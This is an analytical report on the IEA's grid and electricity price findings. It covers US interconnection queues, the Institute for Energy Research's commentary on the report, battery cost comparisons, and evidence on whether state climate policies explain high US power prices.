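Non-firm connections also carry a financial risk, because operators normally limit these users first and typically pay them no compensation. If the cuts coincide with high prices, losing a small share of output can mean losing a larger share of revenue. Developers seem willing to accept this where the alternative is a long wait. In the Netherlands, the transmission operator TenneT expects new rules, including non-firm contracts, to free 9 GW, and by April 2025 more than 70 GW of projects had applied for such contracts. With interest this strong, flexible contracts can also run out.

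The IEA estimates that technology could admit another 450-700 GW. The table gives its estimates for each measure used alone.

| Measure | How it works | Gain where installed | Lead time | World potential if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating | Adjusts a line's limit to the weather | 20–30% | 1–2 years | 165–230 GW |
| Dynamic transformer rating | Does the same for transformers | 5–15% | 1–2 years | 75–115 GW |
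| Topology optimization | Reroutes power by switching circuit breakers | 5–15% | 1–2 years | 75–120 GW |
| Advanced power flow control | Diverts power from full lines to emptier ones | 10–20% | 2–3 years | 165–260 GW |
| Storage as a transmission asset | Keeps batteries ready for a line failure, so lines need less spare room | 30–40% | 2–3 years | 95–140 GW |
| Reconductoring | Puts better wires on existing towers | 50–100% | 3–4 years | 255–320 GW |
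| Voltage uprating | Raises the voltage of a line | 100–200% | 4–7 years | 360–460 GW |

The last column adds up to 1,190-1,645 GW, far above the IEA's combined 450-700 GW, because several measures often relieve the same congested spot. The sum is easy to confuse with the 1,200-1,600 GW that the IEA gives for technology and non-firm connections together, but the similarity is a coincidence.

If the IEA's rough estimate is right, about half to two thirds of the backlog could therefore connect without waiting for new lines. The IEA extrapolated from operators' public statements, case studies and general data on each country's grid, and did not check local limits such as substation capacity. France's static non-firm contracts opened up 18 GW in four years, according to its grid operator, and the IEA's low estimate for the world is more than 40 times that. The two technologies with the most potential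 also need three to seven years, which extends "near term" to the end of the forecast. Electrek's criticism of "modeling optimism" has some basis, though the IEA says the gains depend on new rules and timely installation.

### What is happening in US queues

Berkeley Lab counted 2,061 GW of power plants and storage actively seeking a US grid connection at the end of 2025, the American Public Power Association reported in July. This figure isn't directly comparable with the IEA's worldwide 2,500 GW, so it doesn't show that the US has over 80% of the world's backlog. Berkeley Lab counts every active request, including early ones, while the IEA counts only advanced projects.

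The amount of US solar and wind power waiting for the grid depends on the definition used. Berkeley Lab counts 993 GW, of which about 320 GW has a draft or signed connection agreement, based on the lab's percentages. The IEA counts just over 150 GW as late-stage. An article could use any of these three figures, and the largest is more than six times the smallest.

The US queue is shrinking, mostly because developers are withdrawing projects. According to the data firm Interconnection.fyi, 733 GW of projects withdrew in 2025, while 481 GW joined and 50 GW began operating. The firm's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that withdrawals slowed to 245 GW in the first half of 2026, and that there are signs the remaining projects are moving faster.

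Regulators wanted some of these withdrawals. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, adopted reforms in 2023 that require developers to pay a deposit and show rights to at least 90% of the land they need. Grid operators added their own rules. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, found that the seven regional operators had dropped 460 GW from their queues since 2023, led by reforms in California, New York and the mid-Atlantic region. Changes in tax policy also pushed projects out. S&P Global (2026) attributes the falling share of renewables and storage partly to the faster phaseout of tax credits and partly to a surge in proposed gas plants. Renewables and storage still make up 83% of the capacity it tracks. The Institute for Energy Research, a policy group opposed to renewable mandates,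 cited that mix to question the queue's value.

| Count | Date | Capacity | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, world | 2025 | Over 2,500 GW | Advanced renewables, storage and large users |
| Berkeley Lab, US | End of 2025 | 2,061 GW | All active requests from power plants and storage |
| Interconnection.fyi, US | End of June 2026 | 1,919 GW | Power plants and storage in the national queue |
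| S&P Global, US | June 2026 | 1,740 GW | Power plants and storage in the queues it tracks |
| IEA, US | 2025 | Over 150 GW | Late-stage solar and wind only |

Waiting times are the stronger evidence that the US has a problem. The median project that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had applied well over three years earlier, according to the American Public Power Association's account of the Berkeley Lab data, and projects typically take more than five years to start operating. Of the capacity in applications from 2000 to 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. Even after signing an agreement, more than 40% drop out. But four large grid operators, including those of Texas and California, signed agreements for record amounts of capacity in 2025. It is too early to tell how much of the improvement comes from the reforms.

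The grid doesn't explain every delay. *Nearly 60 Gigawatts of US Clean Power Stalled, Trade Group Finds* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the American Clean Power Association found 59 GW of US clean energy projects running an average of 19 months late. The group blamed supply constraints and regulatory barriers as well as long connection times. In *US AI boom faces electric shock*, a Reuters column about technology companies' need for power, Bousso (2026) adds a shortage of gas turbines, which more grid capacity would not fix.

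Some US companies already offer large users the kind of deal the IEA recommends. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central US, agreed in September 2025 to study requests within 90 days if a data center brings its own generation or accepts interruptions. The California utility PG&E cut connection times from 18-22 months to around 2-5 months for large customers that pay upfront for the necessary transmission work. These deals are counterexamples to "can't keep up", but they favor companies with money or flexibility, and any new lines still have to be built after a faster study.

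### How fair is "not ready"?

"Not ready" describes the connection process much better than the service existing customers receive. The IEA cites a winter assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards. The assessment found US resources adequate for a normal winter peak but vulnerable to widespread cold snaps. A queue of unbuilt solar farms does not by itself put existing customers at risk of outages, but it can later if old plants close and demand grows before replacements connect.

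"Not ready" fairly describes the grid in places where new projects wait five years to connect, and Electrek was right to make grids the main story. The phrase is misleading if readers take it to mean that nothing more can connect until new lines are built. OilPrice's summary points could give that impression, but Electrek's text explains that more can connect before then.

The biggest recent change to the IEA's US renewables forecast was a cut of almost half, which followed changes in federal policy. Queues did not cause that cut either. The forecast is now almost 250 GW, of which about 217 GW would be wind and large solar farms. The 150 GW already at a late stage would cover more than two thirds of that 217 GW if developers built all of it. They probably won't, because many US projects drop out even after signing an agreement, so the forecast will depend on projects now further back in the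 queue.

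## How did the Institute for Energy Research use the report?

The Institute for Energy Research (IER), the policy group that cited the makeup of US queues to question their value, published a commentary on *Electricity 2026* the month it was released. The commentary first summarizes the IEA's forecasts for demand and grids, then blames government policies for high electricity prices, using Democratic-voting US states as its example. The IEA did not draw that conclusion, though some of its figures support parts of it.

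### The group and its funding

The Institute for Energy Research (IER) was founded in 1989 and holds that free energy markets are the best answer to energy and environmental problems, according to its *Who We Are*. It wants government policies to be "predictable, simple, and technology neutral". In another statement of its aims, IER lists differential taxation, price controls and import restrictions among the programs it opposes.

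IER is a tax-exempt charity with revenue of about $2.3 million in 2024. It says that individuals, foundations and corporations fund it and that it takes no government money, but its "about" page names no donors. InfluenceWatch, a database run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists ExxonMobil, the American Petroleum Institute and the coal company Peabody Energy as donors. An older DeSmog article, *Institute for Energy Research Admits It Was Behind Anti-Wind Study*, put ExxonMobil's gifts since 1998 at $307,000. *Institute for Energy Research / American Energy Alliance*, a profile by the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group hostile to IER, records $97,495 from two Koch organizations in 2015 and $173,380 from the Charles Koch Foundation in 2016. These records are too old to show who funded IER's work in 2026, and they don't show whether its claims about prices are right.

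IER's partner organization, the American Energy Alliance, takes the same arguments to voters. Thomas Pyle, a former lobbyist for Koch Industries, runs both. On 2 February 2026, four days before the IEA published *Electricity 2026*, the American Energy Alliance's *Whose Policies Are Increasing Electricity Rates?* (2026) used an IER report to blame Democratic states for high prices. IER's commentary ends with the same argument, so IER did not get it from the IEA's report.

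### What IER took and what it added

IER titled the commentary *Global Electricity Demand is Projected to Grow Over 3.5%...* and gave its date only as February 2026. The figure in the title is accurate, since the IEA wrote "more than 3.5%" in its press release and 3.6% in the full report.

Much of IER's wording comes from Electrek, a green energy site. IER credits Electrek for two passages but follows it in others too. The IEA lists the places with strong battery growth as California, Germany, South Australia, Texas and the United Kingdom. Electrek moved Texas to second place, and IER uses the same order. IER also repeats Electrek's own inference that demand will grow "far quicker" than grids in many regions, but the paragraph begins "According to the International Energy Agency", so readers would attribute the inference to the agency.

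IER quotes Keisuke Sadamori from the IEA's press release, so it looked beyond Electrek's article. But every IEA forecast in the commentary appears in one of those two short texts, and IER uses none of the price figures in the full report.

| IER's claim | What the IEA wrote | What Electrek wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Household prices have outpaced incomes in many countries | The same | The same |
| High costs are forcing energy-intensive industries offshore | Price gaps put pressure on competitiveness | High costs are "squeezing" these industries |
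| Government policies are the main cause | Gas prices, networks, taxes and fees all contribute | Nothing about the cause |
| Queued wind and solar contribute very little to peak demand | Renewables make up most of the queue | Nothing about peak demand |
| Battery storage is very expensive | Battery costs continue to fall | "None of this comes cheap", about the power system in general |
| Blue-state policies made household prices soar | Prices rose faster in three named states | Nothing about state prices |

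The commentary's layout makes some of these additions hard to spot. IER opens with five "Key Takeaways", the first four of which restate the IEA's findings. The fifth starts with another IEA finding, that household prices have outpaced incomes in many countries, but then adds that high costs are forcing industry offshore, "mainly due to government policies", without marking either addition as IER's own.

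IER also makes smaller changes, such as turning Electrek's "battery storage" into "expensive battery storage". The IEA attributes demand growth in rich countries to things like electric vehicles and air conditioners, while IER describes electrification as "pushed by their political leaders". IER also leaves out the forecast that renewables and nuclear will supply half of the world's electricity by 2030, which both Electrek and the IEA's press release included. This is a large omission because IER's commentary calls for "reliable energy sources" to meet the new demand.

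### Household prices

The IEA's figures for households support IER's statement about prices and incomes, but much more strongly for Europe than for the United States.

| Change, 2019-2024 | Household electricity price | Net earnings | General inflation | Price rise after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 23% | 23% | about 2% |
| European Union | 36% | 25% | 22% | about 11% |

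(The earnings are those of a two-earner couple with two children. The last column is calculated from the others.)

A US household that paid $150 a month for electricity in 2024 would have paid about $119 for the same amount in 2019. If the price had risen only as fast as inflation, the 2024 bill would have been about $146. The increase beyond inflation was less than $4 a month on average, though it varied widely between states. The IEA also found that electricity's share of US household spending fell slightly over these years, while it rose in many EU countries. It noted that higher prices typically hit low- and moderate-income households harder.

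US prices then rose another 5% in 2025, to 32% above their 2019 level. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara (2026) found in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* that household prices roughly tracked inflation in 2019-2024 but rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025. IER's talk of escalating prices therefore fits 2025 better than the five years before it.

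The IEA attributes the 2025 rise in US wholesale electricity prices mostly to gas. Wholesale prices rose by about 30%, to $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), as the main US gas price rose by about 56%. A cold winter added to demand. In the EU, wholesale prices rose by about 10%, to $95 per MWh, close to the 9% rise in the European gas price. IER does not mention gas prices as a cause.

Weather and renewables also affected wholesale prices, sometimes in ways IER would not expect. Weak winds raised prices in Germany and the United Kingdom because gas plants, and in Germany also coal plants, had to generate more. In Australia, where renewable output grew, prices fell by around 20%. The IEA says batteries there reduced price spikes by replacing more expensive gas and coal at peak times. Critics of wind power could fairly respond that the German and British cases show how depending on the weather can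 raise prices.

IER has a stronger case when it comes to what governments add to bills, most of which wholesale prices also leave out. Taxes, levies and other charges made up 28% of the average EU household price in the first half of 2025, or just under 80 euros per MWh. Network costs accounted for another 27% in 2024. Delivering electricity requires networks under any policy, though some grid spending serves new wind and solar farms.

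Carbon permits are also a policy cost, but the wholesale price already includes them. The IEA names more expensive permits as a second reason for the EU's 2025 price increase. At the average permit price of about 75 euros a ton, a gas plant that emits 0.4 tons per MWh pays about 30 euros per MWh for permits, and a coal plant that emits 0.9 tons pays about 68 euros. The gas plant's permit cost is roughly a third of the average EU wholesale price, although it is fully passed on only when such a plant sets the market price.

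This may partly explain why household prices rose by 89% in Poland and 81% in Czechia between 2019 and early 2025, compared with 34% across the EU. Both countries rely on coal more than most EU members. If so, their price increases are evidence that carbon pricing is costly, but not that renewables are.

Some governments have started to cut these charges. Denmark is reducing the tax part of household electricity prices by 99% for 2026 and 2027, which will cost the state nearly 2 billion euros. The United Kingdom is cutting a renewable energy charge on household bills by 75% and dropping another levy, which should save a household around £150 a year. IER mentions neither country's cuts in its commentary, though they are large enough to matter to its argument.

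The IEA and IER both dislike heavy electricity taxes, but for nearly opposite reasons. IER objects to governments pushing electrification, while the IEA says that taxing electricity more than gas discourages households from switching to electric heating. In the EU, the tax on a unit of electricity averages 2.2 times the tax on a unit of natural gas, and in Germany the tax on electricity alone exceeds the whole price of gas.

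### Is industry moving offshore?

The best support for IER's claim about industry is the gap in electricity prices between Europe and the United States. The IEA estimates that energy-intensive industries in the EU paid over twice as much for electricity as their US competitors in 2025, and about 50% more than those in China. EU prices for these firms were around 1.6 times their 2019 level.

That comparison uses the industrial price in Texas for the US, not a national average, so the gap with other states could be quite different. For the EU, it assumes that firms receive the maximum aid governments are allowed to pay them to offset the cost of carbon permits. Permits therefore explain less of the gap with Texas than of the gap in wholesale prices.

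Some of the difference clearly comes from policy. From 2027, the United Kingdom plans to exempt over 7,000 businesses from charges that pay for renewables and backup capacity. It expects this to cut their electricity prices by up to £40 per MWh, or as much as 25%. If removing government charges can lower industrial prices that much, a good part of IER's point holds, at least for Britain.

But the IEA's prices chapter does not describe factories moving abroad. The closest it comes is a European Central Bank estimate that a permanent 10% rise in electricity prices could cut employment in energy-intensive industries by 2%. The IEA also reports that EU industrial electricity use fell by about 6% in both 2022 and 2023, and links this to production declines during the energy crisis. Some of that production may have gone overseas, but a factory can also cut output or close without a replacement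 opening elsewhere.

In the United States, by contrast, the IEA forecasts growth in industrial electricity demand through 2030, supported by "reshoring" (the return of manufacturing from abroad) and new semiconductor and battery plants. IER's sentence about offshoring doesn't name a country, so US readers could easily think it describes their own.

### The $126 battery

IER's remark about peak demand has some basis. Solar farms produce nothing on a winter evening, when demand can be very high, and wind may be weak at any hour. Solar helps more on hot afternoons, when air conditioners run hard and the sun is still up. The queue also contains batteries, which can store midday power for the evening. IER separately calls batteries too expensive, so its argument about the queue depends heavily on one cost figure.

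IER puts the average cost of battery storage at $126 per MWh, double that of a new combined-cycle gas plant and four times that of new solar. A combined-cycle plant uses waste heat from its gas turbine to generate more electricity, which makes it efficient to run for long periods. IER copied the numbers correctly from the EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), which covers plants that would start operating in 2030. But IER left out the combustion turbine, a simpler gas plant that utilities mostly run at peak times. The EIA estimates its cost at $134 per MWh, slightly more than battery storage.

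The EIA updated its estimates in *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), two months after IER's commentary. The table gives the averages from both editions in dollars per MWh, including tax credits.

| Technology | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Battery storage | 126.20 | 152.61 |
| Gas, combustion turbine | 133.88 | 172.57 |
| Gas, combined-cycle | 64.55 | 77.46 |
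| Solar | 31.86 | 58.33 |
| Solar with a battery | 53.44 | 94.20 |

(The first column is in 2024 dollars and the second in 2025 dollars.)

These are levelized costs, meaning the average revenue per MWh that an owner would need to recover the cost of building and running the equipment. The method, set out in the EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook* (2026), works roughly like this:

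cost per MWh = (yearly construction and upkeep costs ÷ hours of full output a year) + running costs + fuel − tax credits

A battery buys electricity to charge instead of buying fuel. An example with invented numbers shows that the hours matter a great deal.

1. Two identical machines each produce one megawatt and cost $87,600 a year to finance and maintain.
2. The first runs 10% of the time, or 876 hours. Its fixed cost is $87,600 ÷ 876 = $100 per MWh.
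3. The second runs 40% of the time, or 3,504 hours. Its fixed cost is $87,600 ÷ 3,504 = $25 per MWh.

The machine is no worse in the first case. Its owner simply spreads the same bill over fewer hours.

The EIA assumes that batteries and combustion turbines run 10% of the time, because grid operators need them mainly when demand is high or other plants are unavailable. In the 2025 edition, it assumes up to 40% for new combined-cycle plants. Multiplying each cost per megawatt-hour by the hours run in a year gives about $111,000 for one megawatt of battery and $226,000 for one megawatt of combined-cycle gas. The battery therefore costs about half as much per megawatt each year, even though it costs about twice as much per megawatt-hour. But the gas plant delivers four times as much energy and can keep running through a long cold spell, when a battery would run out within hours.

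The comparison with solar makes even less sense. A battery generates no electricity, and its $126 includes the price of electricity from other plants. It makes money by buying electricity when prices are low and selling it when they are high. A battery with a total cost of $126 per MWh, including charging, would make a profit if it sold in the evening at $150. A solar farm with a cost of $32 per MWh would lose money if it could sell only at midday, when a glut of solar power had pushed the price down to $20. The EIA calls direct comparisons of this kind "misleading" in a headline two pages before the figures that IER used.

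IER can still argue that batteries are costly. The EIA's battery estimate includes a 30% federal tax credit on construction, which gas turbines do not receive. Without the credit, the battery would probably cost more than the turbine in the 2025 edition. Solar with a battery was cheaper than combined-cycle gas in that edition but costs more in the next one, after Congress cut solar tax credits. IER's comparison with solar is out of date, since a battery now costs about 2.6 times as much as solar instead of four times.

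In the same document, the EIA found that new solar cost less than combined-cycle gas in most regions even without the tax credit, which weakens another IER claim, that governments must pay "massive subsidies" to make green technologies profitable. The agency's warning about direct comparisons applies here too, but IER can hardly dismiss the solar costs when it relies on the document's battery costs.

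IER's figures for China are also hard to reconcile with "very expensive". It reports that China plans to expand its battery capacity from 73.8 GW at the end of 2024 to 180 GW by the end of 2027, at a cost of $35.2 billion. That is about $330 per kilowatt, far below the usual price of a new US gas plant, though most US buyers can't get Chinese prices. IER also notes that China added 80 to 100 GW of coal plants in 2025, but omits the IEA's finding that China's coal-fired output fell that year as renewables grew and demand slowed.

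### Three states in one sentence

IER ends by arguing that blue-state policies, such as renewable mandates and cap and trade, "have driven residential electricity costs to skyrocket" compared with those in red states. For evidence, it refers readers to its own *Blue States, High Rates* (2025), written with the group Always On Energy Research two months before *Electricity 2026* came out.

The IEA's prices chapter contains figures that IER could have used. The IEA reports in one sentence that household electricity prices have risen by 32% nationwide since 2019, but by 68% in California, 47% in New York and 38% in Illinois, all of which voted for the Democratic candidate in 2020 and 2024. That sentence is missing from *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*, the IEA's shorter web version of the chapter, so anyone who relied on that page would not have seen it.

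The IEA lists the three states only as examples of faster increases and does not explain why the increases occurred. It does not report how many Republican states also exceeded the national average or how many Democratic states stayed below it, and three examples cannot show a pattern across 50 states, let alone its cause.

California's Climate Credit also complicates IER's description of cap and trade as a tax on fossil fuels. The credit returns money from the state's permit sales to electricity customers, so the permit price alone overstates what the policy costs a household. When the IEA compares price levels, it uses California's price after the credit.

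## Do state climate policies explain high power prices?

State climate policies raise electricity prices in some places, but they explain less than half of the gap between expensive and cheap states. The clearest costs come from payments to rooftop solar owners in California and Maine, and from renewable standards in the Northeast. *Blue States, High Rates*, which IER's commentary cites as evidence, goes much further and calls high prices "a choice made by left-wing policymakers".

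### The case against blue states

The Institute for Energy Research and its co-author, Always On Energy Research, used EIA average electricity prices for January to August 2025, with homes, shops and factories combined. They counted a state as blue if it voted for the Democratic presidential candidate in both 2020 and 2024, red if it voted Republican both times, and purple if it switched.

The pattern they found is real. Among the 48 contiguous states, 14 had prices above the national average of 13.54 cents per kWh, and 12 of those (86%) were blue. Eight of the ten cheapest states were red. Independent Women's *Blue state electricity prices are a choice not geography* (2026) reports that in updated data covering all of 2025, the blue share of above-average states was still 86% and nine of the ten cheapest states were red.

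To explain the pattern, IER profiles five states. In New York, it blames high prices on a requirement for 70% renewable electricity by 2030, carbon permits, the closure of the Indian Point nuclear plant, a ban on fracking and the state's rejection of gas pipelines. In California, it blames renewable targets, an emissions cap, nuclear closures, and subsidies for rooftop solar and electric car charging. Its good examples are Florida, Louisiana and Kentucky, which burn mostly gas or coal and have no such mandates.

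Some of the policies on this list can't have raised prices in 2025 because they weren't in force. New York's governor delayed the cap-and-trade rules under the state's 2019 climate law. IER treats the delay as an admission that the rules would be expensive, which is a fair point about future costs but doesn't explain 2025 bills. (New York does pay for permits under an older regional program.) California's plan to end sales of new gasoline cars by 2035 hasn't taken effect either, and IER notes that Congress withdrew the federal waiver it needed.

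IER also repeats a claim by the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, that New York's household electricity prices rose 36% from 2019 to 2024, nearly three times as fast as the national average. *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* (Millican, Arent and Sandalow, 2026) uses EIA data to put the national increase at roughly 27%, so New York's prices rose about 1.3 times as fast.

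Florida is an odd choice of model because its price, 13.27 cents, was the highest of any red state except Alaska, and six blue states were cheaper. Presidential votes are also a poor measure of "which party controls their state capitol", which IER says determines people's bills. Louisiana had a Democratic governor from 2016 to early 2024, and Kentucky has had one since 2019, though both states have Republican legislatures.

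The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had made much the same case a year earlier. In *Why Electricity Prices Are Soaring in Blue States*, Loyola, Dayaratna and Weiss (2024) found that households in the five most expensive states paid 2.6 times as much per kWh as those in the five cheapest, up from twice as much in 2004. They write that Democratic-controlled states with a renewable standard above 35% are very likely to be among the most expensive. They also blame the design of regional power markets, where they say subsidized solar farms push midday prices so low that coal, gas and nuclear plants can't recover their costs and investors stop building them.

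IER counts New Hampshire as a blue state, while Loyola and colleagues list it as an expensive state that Democrats don't control, and blame New York for blocking pipelines that could have supplied it. They also excuse Alaska because it is remote, and treat Washington State as an anomaly because its rivers provide cheap hydropower. These exceptions are reasonable, but geography could also explain prices in many of the states that fit the pattern.

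### How a policy reaches a bill

Under a renewable portfolio standard, the owner of a wind or solar farm receives one certificate for every megawatt-hour the farm generates. Electricity suppliers must hold enough certificates to cover the required share of their sales. Suppose, for illustration, that the share is 30% and a certificate costs $30.

1. For every 100 MWh it sells, the supplier buys 30 certificates, at a cost of $900.
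2. It spreads that cost over all 100 MWh, which adds $9 per MWh, or 0.9 cents per kWh.
3. A household that uses 10,500 kWh a year pays about $95 more.

That cost excludes any effect on wholesale prices. Wind and solar farms burn no fuel, so they displace more expensive plants and can lower the wholesale price. If they lowered it by 0.3 cents, the net cost would be 0.6 cents. But the certificate price leaves out some of the costs of backup plants and new power lines.

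A high target doesn't necessarily make certificates expensive. *Do Renewable Portfolio Standards Deliver Cost-Effective Carbon Abatement?* (Greenstone and Nath, 2021) explains that if existing plants already meet the requirement, competition should push the certificate price toward zero. New Hampshire's standard required 11.5% renewable power after seven years, but the state already had 7.5% at the start, so it needed only 4 percentage points of new supply. If certificates run short, suppliers in most states can instead pay a penalty averaging about $50 per MWh, which would limit the cost in the example to 1.5 cents per kWh.

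Cap and trade raises power prices through the wholesale market. A gas plant's owner adds the cost of permits to its asking price, and when that plant is the most expensive one needed in a given hour, its price becomes the market price. Customers then pay more for nuclear and hydroelectric power too, even though those plants need no permits. Permits add nothing to the price in hours when an emission-free plant sets it. Refunds such as California's Climate Credit offset part of the cost.

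Payments to rooftop solar owners raise prices for a different reason. Under net metering, a utility credits owners for the power they send to the grid, often at the full retail price. At the US averages of 17 cents retail and 5 cents wholesale, the utility loses 17 cents for each kilowatt-hour the panels supply but saves only about 5 cents on wholesale power. Much of the other 12 cents would have paid for wires, which solar owners still use at night. If panels supplied 5% of a utility's sales, the utility would need to collect another 0.6 cents per kWh on the remaining 95%. The real amount depends on whether the panels also save the utility money on its network.

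### What the studies measured

The best analysis of recent price changes comes from Berkeley Lab, the government laboratory that also tracks connection queues. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in inflation-adjusted average prices across the 48 contiguous states from 2019 to 2024. It used a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay constant.

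| Factor | Estimated effect on price, cents per kWh |
|---|---|
| Renewable standard that requires new supply | +0.4 on average in states with one |
| Rooftop solar growing by 5% of a state's sales | +1.1 |
| Wind and solar farms built without a mandate | No detectable increase |
| Heavy reliance on gas, 2021-2023 | +0.9 in the ten most exposed states |
| Factors unique to California, mainly wildfires | +5.0 |

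The model fits well and comes within half a cent of the actual price change in 38 states. It offers some support for IER's view, since most states where prices rose faster than inflation had renewable standards. But about three quarters of the growth in large wind and solar farms happened outside those standards, and that growth had no detectable effect in raising prices. Federal tax credits helped pay for these projects, so taxpayers covered part of the cost, and that part doesn't show up in electricity prices. Coal plant closures, which IER also blames, were associated with slightly lower prices, though that result could be due to chance.

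The policy estimates are less certain than the good fit suggests. With only 48 states, the regression can't separate many causes, and the states that added the most rooftop solar tended to have strict renewable standards. High prices also lead people to buy solar panels, so causation may run both ways. That could help explain why the solar estimate of 1.1 cents is nearly double the 0.6 cents in the example above, although higher local prices and separate solar subsidies would also raise it. Wiser and colleagues found no significant effect from renewable standards in earlier five-year periods such as 2015-2020.

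*Caught in the Current* (Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, extends the comparison to 2025. It also finds that wind and solar growth alone doesn't explain rising prices. In Texas, which has no binding clean energy policy, the share of wind and solar rose by more than 13 percentage points from 2019 to 2025, while prices fell by 0.7 cents after inflation.

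Costs have increased where policies speed up the adoption of renewables in places with weak sun and wind or crowded grids. Rhodium found that the cost of meeting renewable standards rose most in New Jersey, Maine and Rhode Island. Those figures somewhat overstate the net cost, because without the standards these states would probably have bought more gas-fired power, including in 2022, when gas was very expensive.

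Net metering matters mostly in two states. From 2019 to 2025, net-metered solar grew by the equivalent of 12% of electricity sales in Maine and 8% in California, but by an average of only 1.4% elsewhere. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues cite another estimate, that solar growth equal to 5% of sales is associated with a 16% higher price. On a price of 13.5 cents, that would be about 2.2 cents, twice the Berkeley Lab figure. Both estimates link net-metered solar growth to higher prices, but the size of the effect is still quite uncertain.

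### The 11% estimate

Greenstone and Nath, economists at the University of Chicago, found a much larger effect from renewable standards. They used data from 1990 to 2015, by which time 29 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted a standard. They compared how prices changed after a state adopted a standard with how they changed over the same years in states that had not, a method called difference-in-differences. Seven years after adoption, average prices were 1.2 cents per kWh, or 11%, higher than they would have been without the standard. After 12 years they were 1.9 cents, or 17%, higher.

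Other changes in the adopting states could also explain the price increase. Greenstone and Nath tried to rule this out by controlling for other policies, including net metering and the opening of electricity markets to competition. They also compared states only with others in the same region, which should remove some differences in access to cheap gas. They still found a price increase after these checks, and prices in adopting and non-adopting states had not been diverging before adoption.

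The increase of 1.2 cents per kWh is still surprisingly large for the amount of renewable power involved. After seven years, the standards required new renewable supply equal to only 2.2% of generation. The increase equals $12 per MWh on all electricity sold. Divided by 2.2%, that is about $545 for each additional megawatt-hour of renewable power, more than ten times the average penalty for not having a certificate.

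Greenstone and Nath attribute the difference to costs that certificates don't capture, such as power lines, backup plants and payments to the owners of plants that run less. They find some evidence that transmission and distribution account for a substantial part of it. But utilities also spend on networks for reasons unrelated to renewables, and $545 is a large amount to attribute to indirect costs when the shares of wind and solar are so small.

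Critics responded to an early version of the paper in 2019. In that version, Greenstone and Nath found the same 11% price rise but put the required increase in renewable power even lower, at 1.8 percentage points. *What That Flashy Renewable Energy Paper Got Wrong*, by the environmental group NRDC, replied that meeting the standards cost the average household $2.30 a month in 2017, or 2% of its bill. World Resources Institute's *29 States Have Clean Electricity Standards. Are They Good Policy?* (2019) cited the same 2% from two government laboratories and added that renewables were expensive mainly in the early years, when the required shares were very low.

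Axios' *Renewable portfolio standards have delivered cheaper renewable energy* (2019) argued that the study's method offered little guidance for policy and that a full accounting of benefits would give a different result. The American Clean Power Association's *Fact check*, the wind industry's reply, accused the economists of "unrealistic assumptions and faulty logic". Benefits such as cleaner air help determine whether a standard is worthwhile, but they don't show that the price estimate is wrong.

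The 2% figure covers only the direct cost of compliance. It also leaves out any fall in wholesale prices, so the true effect could be below 2%. The effect probably lies between 2% and 11%, and the 11% figure is a poor guide to what a standard adopted today would cost. A later abstract of *Do Renewable Portfolio Standards Deliver Cost-Effective Carbon Abatement?* keeps the 11% but reports signs that the cost of each further increase in required clean power fell after 2010.

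Berkeley Lab's 0.4-cent figure doesn't directly contradict the Chicago result. It measures only what standards added in 2019-2024, while Greenstone and Nath measured the standards' total effect since adoption.

### Party or region?

IER's price table allows a simple check of how much state power prices depend on party. The averages below count each state equally and leave out Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, D.C.

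| Group | States | Average price, cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1 | 27.1 |
| Blue, New England to Maryland | 10 | 21.2 |
| Blue, elsewhere | 7 | 11.8 |
| Purple | 6 | 12.9 |
| Red | 24 | 10.8 |

The 18 blue states average 17.9 cents, about 7 cents more than the red states. Outside California and the Northeast, the difference is only 1 cent. The seven cheaper blue states have climate policies too. Minnesota, New Mexico, Oregon, Virginia and Washington all have laws requiring carbon-free electricity by 2050 or sooner.

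Independent Women tries to answer the geography objection by comparing the original thirteen colonies, which now have very different prices, but this doesn't hold geography constant because the colonies stretched from New Hampshire to Georgia. Virginia, the only blue state among the four southernmost, also had slightly lower prices than North Carolina, South Carolina and Georgia in IER's table.

Fuel is expensive in the Northeast. Pipelines into the region fill up in winter, when homes need gas for heating. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues note that New England then sometimes relies on imported LNG at international prices. Pennsylvania, a purple state with large gas reserves, paid 13.8 cents, while New York paid 21.5.

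IER's reply that pipelines are partly a political choice is a good one, and New York did refuse some. That supports its broader claim that state decisions affect prices. But blocking a pipeline is a different policy from mandating renewables, and the cost of blocking one depends on the price of gas. A new pipeline would also do nothing about old poles and wires.

Local distribution and high-voltage transmission are a large expense in every region. Private utilities' yearly capital spending on local distribution has risen by 35% since 2019, as they replace aging equipment and prepare for storms. Spending on transmission added an estimated 0.4 to 0.8 cents per kWh in New England, California and the mid-Atlantic market. In New England and California, much of that money went to local reliability, replacing old equipment, and protection from storms and fires, none of which brings in cheaper power.

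Storms raise power prices in both red and blue states. Storm repairs accounted for about 2.5 cents per kWh of Central Maine Power's rates in 2025, according to Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues. Entergy Louisiana customers are paying an estimated 1.2 cents per kWh for 15 years, and Duke Energy Florida added about $31 a month to the average household bill for a year. Louisiana's power remains cheap despite this charge, so IER is right that storms don't have to make a state's power expensive.

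California's wildfire costs are harder to dismiss as a cause of high prices. They made up 17% of the revenue the state's three big private utilities needed in mid-2024, up from 1.7% in 2019. Wiser and colleagues calculate that the 2024 share equals about 4 cents per kWh. IER credits Florida with keeping prices low despite hurricanes, but its profile of California doesn't mention wildfires.

State laws unrelated to climate policy also affect these costs. Millican and colleagues point out that utilities in some western states are liable for fires even when they weren't negligent.

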